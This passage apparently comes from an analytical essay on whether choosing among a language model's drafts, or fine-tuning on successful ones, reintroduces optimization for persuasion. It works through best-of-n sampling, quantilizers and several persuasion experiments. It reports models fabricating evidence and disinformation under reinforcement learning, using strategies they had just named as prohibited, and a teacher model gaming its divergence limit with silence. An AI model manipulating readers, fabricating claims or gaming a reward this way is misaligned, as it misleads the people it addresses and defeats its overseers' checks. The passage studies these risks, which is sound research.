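The last step holds because $F$ for the winning letter is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages $-1/n$. With 12 drafts, the divergence is about 1.57 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Since $e^{1.57}$ is about 4.8, selection makes a typical winning letter nearly five times as common as it was before selection.

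Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As the number of drafts increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. They also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely single output. If no letter has a probability above one in a million, the error with 12 drafts is under 0.0003 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for whole letters.

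### Twelve drafts of the water-charge letter

Suppose 2 per cent of the imitator's drafts are manipulative and the council sends the highest-scoring of 12. If manipulative drafts always score highest, the council sends a manipulative letter whenever the 12 include one. The chance that they include none is $0.98^{12}$, or 78.5 per cent, so 21.5 per cent of the letters sent are manipulative, close to the ceiling of 24 per cent. If the score is unrelated to manipulation, the figure stays at 2 per cent.

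In an intermediate case, the officer can only sort drafts into persuasive and unpersuasive. Suppose 60 per cent of manipulative drafts and 20 per cent of the others count as persuasive, and she sends a persuasive draft at random, or any draft at random if none is persuasive. Of every 1,000 drafts, 20 are manipulative, and 12 of those are persuasive. Of the other 980, 196 are persuasive. Manipulative drafts are therefore 12 of the 208 persuasive ones, or 5.8 per cent. About 6 per cent of the time she has no persuasive draft, and the risk of sending a manipulative one is then only 1 per cent, so the overall risk is about 5.5 per cent.

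The table adds a case in which scores follow a bell curve and manipulative drafts score one standard deviation higher on average.

| How manipulative drafts score | 1 draft | 2 drafts | 12 drafts | 300 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as other drafts | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% count as persuasive, against 20% of others | 2% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 2% | 3.0% | about 7% | about 20% |
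| Always highest | 2% | 4.0% | 21.5% | 99.8% |

If the officer judges only whether a draft is persuasive, extra drafts soon stop making a difference, because once she has a persuasive one she has no reason to prefer another. A finer score still separates good drafts from slightly better ones, so extra drafts keep raising the share of chosen letters that are manipulative. Using a reward model to choose among several hundred letters is therefore more worrying than having an officer with the same taste choose among a dozen.

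Nobody knows which row describes real residents. In the simulated Old Bailey trials, false information and plain logical appeal were both among the tactics that moved the juror most, which would put the juror somewhere between the top and bottom rows.

Selection can also make letters fairer. If manipulative drafts always scored lowest, choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts would cut the share of manipulative letters from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. Selection matters only if the drafts differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their reward model added less to the persuasiveness of commercial models partly because those models' replies were more alike.

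### Fine-tuning on the drafts that worked

Best-of-n sampling requires drawing and scoring several drafts for every letter the council sends. Rejection fine-tuning does this during training, so the model can then write a single draft and send it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used the method to train models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, each preceded by some reasoning. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities then said which message they preferred. El and Zou kept the majority's choice along with its reasoning, discarded the other, and fine-tuned the model on what they had kept. If $m_y$ is the preferred text about subject $a$, the loss is

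$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right],$$

which, as they put it, "reduces to standard supervised fine-tuning".

This is the same loss used to train the imitator, but applied to texts that readers preferred instead of texts that campaigners wrote. The defence of imitation relied on its training formula having no term for residents' reactions. The formula for rejection fine-tuning has no such term either, even though readers' reactions determined which texts were used. So an auditor who inspected only the training code could not tell whether a system had been optimized to persuade. She would have to find out where the texts came from and why others were discarded.

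Rejection fine-tuning is in fact a form of reinforcement learning. Give each kept draft a reward of 1 and each discarded draft a reward of 0. The training step for reinforcement learning then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(x)\,\right] = P(\text{kept})\;\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{kept}}\left[\,\nabla \log \pi(x)\,\right].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary imitation step on the kept drafts, multiplied by the share of drafts the contractor kept. So the first step goes in the same direction under reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning. Later steps differ because reinforcement learning draws new drafts from the changed model, while rejection fine-tuning keeps imitating the old ones.

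Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the relation for the whole of training. When rewards are sparse, fine-tuning on filtered texts maximizes a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes. One can derive such a bound from the fact that a positive number $t$ is never less than $1 + \ln t$. If $\mu$ is the model that wrote the drafts, then

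$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}\,r(x)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[r(x)\left(1 + \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}\right)\right].$$

The new model $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side only in the average of $r(x)\ln\pi(x)$, which is the imitation objective on the kept drafts. Improving the imitation therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward.

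A contractor can also use graded rewards. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that weighting each successful text by its reward trains the model to imitate a version of the original texts in which successful ones are more common. In their framework, supervised fine-tuning is the special case where every text has the same reward and comes from a fixed source outside the model. They also point out that training only on successes pushes a model to stay near the source of its texts, so it can improve only so much before someone has to sample new texts.

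The counterfactual test from the discussion of premise B distinguishes rejection fine-tuning from imitation, provided that drafts are chosen again for the retraining. When what persuades residents changes, retraining changes the letters of the model fine-tuned on successful drafts but not those of the pure imitator.

### Several rounds of keeping and copying

Suppose the contractor repeats the procedure. In each round, the model writes a very large number of drafts, one resident reads each draft, and the contractor keeps the ones that persuaded their reader. The contractor then trains the model until it writes manipulative letters exactly as often as they occur among the kept drafts.

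As before, 60 per cent of manipulative drafts and 20 per cent of the others persuade. The contractor therefore keeps manipulative drafts at three times the rate of the others, and each round triples the odds that a letter is manipulative. The odds start at 2 to 98, and after $t$ rounds they are $3^t \times 2/98$. Over four rounds, the share of manipulative letters rises from 2 per cent to 5.8, then 15.5, then 35.5, and then about 62 per cent.

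These figures assume that persuasion is partly a matter of chance, so that every manipulative letter has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each new reader. If some letters always persuaded and others never did, a model that copied the kept drafts perfectly would write only persuasive letters after one round. The next round would discard nothing, and the share would stay at 5.8 per cent. The truth is probably in between, since some letters are better than others but no letter works on everyone. The example also assumes that residents don't grow wary of the manipulative letters, that nobody removes them, and that no new letters by campaigners enter the training data.

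The pattern doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which people pick one of $K$ outputs and the next model trains on the picks. They assumed people choose each output with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is how much they like it. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$, so $t$ rounds multiply it by a factor proportional to $e^{tr}$.

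Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to the same result. It maximizes the average reward $r$ minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model, and the best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by an amount proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. So $t$ rounds of picking and copying are equivalent to reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1/t$. Each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though the model is never trained on rewards or rejected outputs.

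Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and they kept 2,500 by simulated choices that favoured aeroplanes. Within ten rounds, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the choices favoured pictures that a separate classifier could label with confidence, a criterion with no obvious connection to any one kind of object. The proportions of the ten kinds still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. Similarly, if a council selects its letters for clarity, they could gradually change in other ways that nobody chose.

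Mixing in fresh human texts slows or stops the drift. In the water-charge example, 2 per cent of campaigners' new letters are manipulative. If these new letters make up half of each round's training data, the share of manipulative letters levels off at about 28 per cent. If they make up four-fifths, it levels off at under 4 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the divergence from the original model stays bounded for ever if drafts that people picked from sets of $K$ make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. That limit is half for choices between two drafts and a twelfth for choices among 12.

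Residents' tastes could also change as they read more of the model's letters. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting preferences drift towards the average of the model's output. If the model trains only on users' picks, any output with a large enough head start eventually drives out the rest, and users come to prefer it. So if an early batch of letters leaned heavily on guilt, the contractor could later measure residents' preferences and correctly find that they responded best to guilt. With enough fixed reference data in each round, the system instead settles into the same state wherever it began.

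### Asking for a letter that won

An officer can get a similar effect without scoring or retraining anything, by asking the imitator for a letter that won its campaign. The imitator is trained to write whatever would probably follow the request, so a good enough one would write as if it had been trained only on successful letters. If manipulative letters win 60 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, adding this request to the instructions raises the share of manipulative letters from 2 to 5.8 per cent, exactly as a round of rejection fine-tuning would.

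The officer could also make a much stronger request, for a letter that ten towns had used in turn and won with every time. If the ten results were independent, the odds that the letter was manipulative would triple ten times, and 99.9 per cent of such letters would be manipulative. A real imitator has probably seen few letters with that record and would have to guess what one looks like.

Even for a single win, the imitator must have learned which letters succeed. Campaigners write about their victories, so its training text contains some of this information. But they may credit the wrong letter, or the wrong part of the right one. Asking for a winning letter would then produce the kind of letter people *believe* wins, which might be no more manipulative or effective than average.

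Almost any instruction changes what an imitator writes, but most do not select for persuasive effect. If the officer says that the town has 9,000 households and an old treatment works, she is describing a situation in which a campaigner might write. The campaign's outcome is not part of that situation, because no campaigner could have known it when writing. An imitator given only the situation writes as people do before they know what will work, whereas one also given the outcome writes as if the result were already known.

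A request like "Write as an experienced campaigner would" is harder to classify. It describes the writer, but campaigners have long careers partly because they win, and to that extent the request also selects for persuasive effect.

### Limiting how hard the selection pushes

A council that wants some benefit from selection could limit the number of drafts it chooses from. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ drafts beats one fresh draft at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. That limit is two-thirds for the better of two drafts, 80 per cent for the best of four and 92 per cent for the best of 12. Most of the advantage comes from the first few drafts, while the ceiling on manipulation rises in proportion to the number of drafts.

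Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a method called a quantilizer, which has an explicit limit. It picks an action at random from the top few per cent of some trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do, instead of taking the best action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10 per cent has at most ten times the expected harm of choosing from the whole trusted distribution. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is a hundred times.

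The reason is the same as for best-of-n sampling. A quantilizer picks at random from only the top share $q$ of actions, whose probabilities must then add up to 1, so each action becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely. This limit applies to every kind of harm, including those nobody thought to measure. If 2 per cent of drafts are manipulative, a letter drawn at random from the top tenth has at most a 20 per cent chance of being manipulative.

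The limit also depends heavily on the base rate. If one draft in ten in that example were manipulative before selection, the ceiling would be 100 per cent. How many bad habits an imitator copies therefore still matters to anyone who plans to select among its drafts, since selection can multiply the frequency of those habits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes imitation and optimization as the two ends of a single scale. With $q = 1$, a quantilizer copies its demonstrators exactly. As $q$ approaches zero, it always chooses the highest-scoring action that any of them might take. Carey built approximate quantilizers by training a model to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. This is nearly the same procedure as rejection fine-tuning, so the proposed safeguard closely resembles the method that could bring optimization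 back. One round of training on the top tenth of human letters can make any kind of letter at most ten times as common as it was among those letters. Three rounds, with each later round selecting from the new model's drafts, raise that limit to a thousand times.

Carey also shows that the performance guarantee fails without a limit on how much *good* the score leaves out. For example, if the score ignores fairness, some low-scoring letters may be far better for the town than their scores suggest, and a quantilizer may never send them. If nobody can set a limit on what the score leaves out, good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrators keeps any guarantee. In Carey's experiments with three simple games, quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard than systems that maximized a flawed score. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, and quantilizers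 did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. In a conversation, the ceilings multiply from one turn to the next. The persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied averaged seven turns. With 12 candidate replies per turn, selection could make a whole conversation of that length up to $12^7$, or about 36 million, times as common as it would otherwise be, and a ceiling that high offers no protection.

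### Why closeness to an imitator is a weak guarantee

Small $n$ and quantilizers keep the council's letters close to what the imitator would write. But the residents care more about how close the letters are to what a decent campaigner would write, and an imitator writes differently from the people it was trained to imitate.

Suppose no campaigner would design a letter to look like a court summons, but the imitator, which was trained on both summonses and letters from councils, does so once in a thousand drafts. Few residents would receive one if the council sent first drafts. But if the false summons always scored highest, choosing the top-scoring draft would make this mistake more common among the letters sent: 1.2 per cent of letters chosen from 12 drafts and 26 per cent of those chosen from 300.

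In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop this argument for systems that combine reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from an imitator. They first observe that divergences do not behave like distances. The optimized system and the demonstrators can both be close to the imitator while the optimized system's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite. This happens if the optimized system sometimes writes even one type of letter that the demonstrators never write.

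The paper's main theorem implies that more training data helps remarkably little in new situations, even though it should teach the imitator what campaigners never do. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the demonstrators behave normally until a certain event happens and then do whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth, so no amount of evidence counts against it. When the event comes, an optimizer can act on the hypothesis while diverging only slightly from the imitator. The limit on that divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on the number of examples.

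Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. It could diverge from the original model by at most 10 nats over the whole conversation, or 20 in a second version.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence was established, continuing it added almost no divergence. A divergence of ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model's better than the 10-nat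 teacher's about 85 per cent of the time.

They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, whose ideal imitator is nothing like a practical system. The amount of divergence also matters for the council. Choosing the best of 12 letters produces a divergence of 1.57 nats, and reaching 10 would take about 60,000 drafts, so the result gives little reason to worry about an officer choosing among a dozen drafts of a printed letter. In a conversation, however, divergence adds up over the turns. Seven turns of choosing among 12 replies can come to about 11 nats, slightly more than the silent teacher's allowance. Even then, selecting replies with a reward model that scores them one at a time doesn't search for a plan that works over the whole conversation, as the teacher's training did.

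Later work on best-of-n sampling supports limiting the number of drafts more than avoiding selection altogether. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a well-chosen number of drafts can give the best achievable results if the model already writes good answers often enough, but that very large numbers lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without a gain in real quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which further selection distorts the output without improving it.

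How bad the errors get depends on how often a score is wildly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that if extreme errors are common enough, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward without moving far from its starting model or doing any better by the real standard. If extreme errors are very rare, a penalty for diverging from the starting model can work. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to be of this safer kind.

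One response is to distrust high scores for unfamiliar texts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that such a rule improves on best-of-n sampling, though only in a deliberately simplified setting. These methods protect whoever relies on the score from its errors. If the council wants votes and a shaming letter wins them, a high score for the letter is accurate and the methods have no error to correct. The resident is then the one who needs protection, and a more accurate persuasion score makes her position worse.

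Cohen and colleagues propose to change the imitator instead, so that it considers every reasonably plausible account of its demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. When the accounts disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a system that stays close to this cautious imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrators. This method would stop the false summons, since campaigners never send one, but would still allow the letter about decent neighbours, which they do send. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

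### An editor with two drafts

Suppose the officer has only two drafts and sends the one she expects to win more support. This can at most double the share of manipulative letters, and the divergence is just 0.19 nats. It would be odd to equate this with running several hundred letters through a reward model. But it still satisfies premise 1 of the objection, which requires only that a message is sent because it will probably change more minds than the other candidates.

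Human writers often choose among drafts. A campaigner who tries two openings and keeps the stronger one has taken the best of two, using her own judgement as the score. A critic who condemns the officer for choosing at all must also condemn most careful persuasive writing. Some people who distrust campaigners may be willing to do that, but other critics must argue that either the amount of selection or the basis for it matters.

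A difference in kind is most plausible in the officer's grounds for choosing a draft. If she asks which draft better explains what the charge will pay for, she is choosing for the reasons the letter gives, whether she has two drafts or three hundred. On Klenk's indifference view, she would not be manipulating anyone. If she asks only which draft will persuade, she meets Klenk's definition of manipulation even with two drafts, though she will do far less damage than a reward model would.

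Real editors usually combine the two kinds of selection. The officer might discard any draft she would be ashamed to defend in public, then send the most persuasive of the rest. If she recognised every manipulative draft, her letters would be as fair as her standards, and the only remaining complaint would be about her motive for choosing the most persuasive one. But that choice can favour manipulative drafts she missed. Suppose she catches half of them, so that about 1 per cent of the drafts that pass are manipulative. If manipulative drafts always score highest, sending the best of 12 that passed brings the share of manipulative letters back up to 11.5 per cent.

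Selection is a matter of degree, and counting drafts can understate it. Suppose the officer builds one letter of twenty sentences, choosing each sentence from two versions that the imitator offers. The divergences from these small choices add up to 3.9 nats, about the same as picking the best of 128 complete letters. A campaigner who revises a letter line by line for effect selects about as hard without any AI system.

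## Experiments that compare imitation with selection for effect

What moves real readers determines how much a council would gain by choosing among an imitator's drafts, and how much worse its letters would become. No experiment has yet measured how such selection affects manipulation, but a few have measured persuasion together with false claims, which are much easier to count.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, in which 42,357 people in the UK, many of whom took part more than once, discussed politics with language models. It is the final version, published in *Science*, of the preprint in which a reward model chose among 12 or 20 candidate replies. Its results for copying and selection match the preprint's, and it also reports how persuasive the models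 were without either.

### Copying successes and selecting replies

Hackenburg and colleagues' most direct test of imitation was a two-by-two experiment. They prepared four versions each of a small and a very large Llama model. The first, the baseline, had only general training in conversation. Supervised fine-tuning taught the second to copy 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier study. The third left the baseline model unchanged but used a reward model to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. The fourth combined copying with selection. All versions were instructed to persuade, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one.

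| | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Copying persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (p = .23) | +4.89 points |
| Selecting the best of 12 replies | +2.32 points (p < .001) | −2.22 points |

The baseline models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. Copying had no detectable effect, and this null result is fairly informative because the sample was large. Judging by the p-value, any benefit was probably below 0.7 points.

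Selection worked about as well on the copying model's drafts as on the baseline model's, with no sign that the two methods interacted (p = .56). A model trained only to copy became markedly more persuasive with selection, without any change to its training. This is some of the best direct evidence for the counterargument that optimization can return after training.

The gain was much smaller for the commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3). Selection had almost no effect on them in one study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next, for a weighted average gain of 0.63 points over a baseline of 9.8. These figures may underestimate the effect of selection, because the reward model compared only replies written under the same persuasion strategy. It could not, for example, replace a personal story with a list of statistics. A council officer choosing among varied letters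 would not have this restriction.

### Why copying helped in another experiment

Dalmiere and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They assigned 835 people in the US to read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Some read neutral texts, and others read texts by GPT-4 or one of three versions of a small Llama model. Fine-tuning the Llama model on persuasive arguments increased the attitude change it produced by 0.30 standard deviations (p = .006). Further training on data about which arguments had worked better added only 0.03 (p = .81).

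| Text that participants read | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained on better and worse arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere and colleagues started from a version of Llama already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome the refusals. The 0.30 gain is therefore the difference between a model trained on persuasive arguments and one last trained on conspiracy websites, and part of it could come from undoing the effects of the conspiracy training. Hackenburg and colleagues' baseline was an ordinary conversational model that already persuaded people quite well, which left less room for imitation to improve it.

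GPT-4's result is another reason for caution, because its texts moved readers no more than neutral ones did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 41 per cent more. The studies differ in country, questions and scales, so the figures don't contradict each other outright. But a test in which GPT-4 appears to have no effect may be a poor guide to how persuasive other models are.

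The experiments also used different training data. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations chosen because they had changed minds. This was closer to rejection fine-tuning, and it had almost no effect. Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned on pairs of claims and arguments from an Anthropic study that compared human writers with Claude models. They did not restrict the data to the arguments that had worked best, so their method was closer to plain imitation of arguers, and it increased persuasion.

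One reason could be that a single success is weak evidence that the wording was persuasive. Suppose differences in wording make opinion shifts vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, while differences between participants and issues contribute a standard deviation of 20. Keeping the third of conversations with the largest shifts would then mostly select for persuadable participants. The wording of those conversations would be only about half a point more persuasive than average.

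A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations can average out much of that luck. If its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the wording's actual persuasiveness, sending the highest-scoring of 12 candidates would gain about 2.4 points. The spreads in this example are invented, and the real experiment used its reward model to select each turn. But the example shows how imitating successful attempts could fail even when selecting with a trained score works. It also suggests that a contractor who fine-tunes a model on letters that each persuaded one resident would reintroduce less optimization than one who trains a reward model first.

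Preference optimization is a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim, where one had shifted its readers' ratings by over two points more than the other. Write $y_w$ for the more successful argument and $y_l$ for the less successful one. For each pair, training reduces

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

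where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The first two terms measure how much more the winner's probability has grown than the loser's. Training pushes that difference towards the target $1/2\tau$ and no further, so the setting $\tau$ limits how hard the method selects. The three values that Dalmiere and colleagues tried correspond to making the winner about 28, 2.7 or 1.8 times likelier relative to the loser than before. They chose the training settings by having another model judge whether the output was coherent, and persuasiveness played no part in that choice.

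The absence of a further gain is weak evidence that selection for effect adds nothing. The comparisons came from the same data as the fine-tuning, so there may have been little left to learn. With about 175 people in each group, the result is also compatible with effects ranging from a loss of roughly 0.18 standard deviations to a gain of 0.24. A gain of 0.24 would equal most of the gain from fine-tuning.

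Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. They found that fine-tuning helped most with readers whose initial agreement was low and hardly at all with those whose initial agreement was high. They did not check the texts for accuracy, pressure or misleading omissions, so the experiment does not show whether the more persuasive model was also more manipulative.

### What selection did to accuracy

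Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

The rise in accuracy after copying may have little to do with persuasion. The copied conversations came from a study of 13 models, including GPT-4o, and a small Llama model would probably get more facts right after learning from better-informed models. A contractor who fine-tuned a model on campaigners' letters might not get the same benefit.

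The loss of accuracy under selection is harder to explain. The chosen replies contained 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If the same rate applied here, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added.

That leaves nearly 2 points for everything else about the chosen replies, such as which facts they used, how well they answered the participant and how hard they pressed. This split is rough, because the rate for strategies may not hold for individual replies. Still, a large part of the gain is unexplained, and it could come from better arguments, manipulation or both.

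Selection could favour false claims because they persuade, or because they accompany something else that does. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than when the same model was told, as usual, to use facts, but it was no more persuasive (−0.73 points, p = .16). They concluded that inaccuracy looked more like a by-product than a cause of persuasion.

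This test was fairly weak. In a conversation with ten claims, 2.51 percentage points is one extra false claim in every four conversations, too few to have changed many minds. A second analysis, which compared all the experimental conditions, is more convincing. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

Telling models to use facts had a similar side effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to argue with information, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten false claims instead of about two.

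Participants left with a false belief have been misled whether the falsehood caused the persuasion or was a by-product of optimizing for it, but the distinction matters to the manipulation objection. On Mills's account, manipulators knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones, which a system that produces false claims as a side effect need not do. The pattern fits Klenk's indifference view very well, however, because the reward model selected replies for their predicted effect, regardless of whether they informed or misinformed the participant.

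Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personal information. The estimated shift in opinion was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across their conditions. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an overall average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Multiplying those averages gives almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of roughly one. The instructions probably contributed a good deal to these differences, so they don't measure the effect of selection alone.

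### Small rates behind large percentages

El and Zou offer the closest test of rejection fine-tuning. They report in the abstract that disinformation on social media increased by 188.6 per cent, which is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. That result comes from a different method, which trained the model to predict readers' comments as well as to copy the preferred posts. With rejection fine-tuning alone, the share reached 3.97 per cent.

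The next table gives the rates before and after rejection fine-tuning for the two models, as flagged by GPT-4o.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.43% (+57%) | 2.28% to 2.41% (+6%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% to 6.97% (+22%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% to 30.01% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.45% (+6%) |
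| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% to 1.69% (+6%) | 0.98% to 1.24% (+27%) |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% to 3.97% (+139%) | 7.78% to 6.64% (−15%) |

Nine of the ten rates went up. The exception was the disinformation rate in Llama's social media posts, which fell as the posts became more popular with the simulated readers. Llama's rate started far higher than Qwen's and was still higher after training. El and Zou's example of disinformation in this setting is a post that gives a bombing's death toll as 80 when the figure in the source article is "at least 78". There is no obvious reason why selecting for popularity would favour errors of that kind, and it could remove some of them by accident.

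Many of the differences are also too small to mean much individually. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, candidates or news stories. If each rate rests on one text per item, Qwen's 57 per cent increase in misrepresentation is a rise from about 9 sales pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. By the same rough calculation, Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 41, clearly exceeds what chance would produce, but Llama's decrease does not. Nearly all the rates moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than most of the individual changes.

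Some of the headline comparisons are also misleading because they pair figures from different training methods or models. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the second is for Llama after the other method. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The 6.3 per cent "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3 per cent against the original model, where 50 per cent would be a tie.

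GPT-4o-mini played all the simulated readers. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish a fabrication that simulated readers would miss. Their results are better evidence that rejection fine-tuning can spread bad habits than of how fast it would spread them among residents. The models had been told to stay truthful, so the results also show that instructions are not a reliable safeguard.

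### Fair demonstrators followed by optimization

Reinforcement learning that rewarded belief change led the prosecutors in the Old Bailey simulations to fabricate more evidence, and Wei and colleagues found that the amount depended on the juror's attitude. The smaller model eventually fabricated something in 73 per cent of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a sceptical one.

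Wei and colleagues then tried starting from better demonstrators, much as a careful contractor would with an imitator. Language models produced prosecutions for 200 trials, and the researchers kept the 614 conversations in which an auditing model found no unacceptable strategy. After two rounds of supervised fine-tuning on these, and before any reinforcement learning, the smaller model used 19 per cent fewer unacceptable strategies per game when trained on its own clean conversations and 45 per cent fewer when trained on those of GPT-5.4-mini. For the larger model, the reductions were 27 and 16 per cent.

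Reinforcement learning then undid much of the improvement from the fair demonstrations, because the reward still favoured unacceptable strategies. The models soon returned to those strategies, although the ones that had copied GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the ones that had not. Models sometimes identified a strategy as prohibited in their written reasoning and then used it anyway.

So an imitator trained on fair letters is safer only while nobody optimizes it further. A council that bought such a model and later trained it on residents' reactions could lose most of that safety benefit. The optimization in the experiment was far stronger than an officer's choice between a few letters, so the result doesn't imply that light selection would have the same effect.

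Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable strategy that the auditor found in a game:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3 \sum_k x_k.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probabilities of conviction at the start and end, $r_f$ is the reward for correct formatting, and $x_k$ is 1 if strategy $k$ appears and 0 if it does not. A sceptical juror starts at 0.1, so the probability can rise by at most 0.9, which equals the penalty for using three unacceptable strategies. Using one increases the reward only if it raises the final probability by more than 0.3.

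With the penalty and written guidance about strategies, the average number of unacceptable strategies fell by 57 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger one. For models that had first copied GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72 and 60 per cent. Clean demonstrations therefore helped more when the later reward supported them.

The penalty made training less effective at increasing persuasion. Without it, training raised the shift in the juror's belief by about 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger. With it, the gains were 27 and 26 per cent, or 31 and 48 per cent after the models copied GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison is approximate because the models had different instructions, but a campaign that cared only about winning would clearly prefer to train without the penalty.

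The penalty reduced coercive language more than it reduced distortion and fabrication, perhaps partly because of its formula. Since $x_k$ records only whether a strategy appears, a prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalizing every false claim would fix this.

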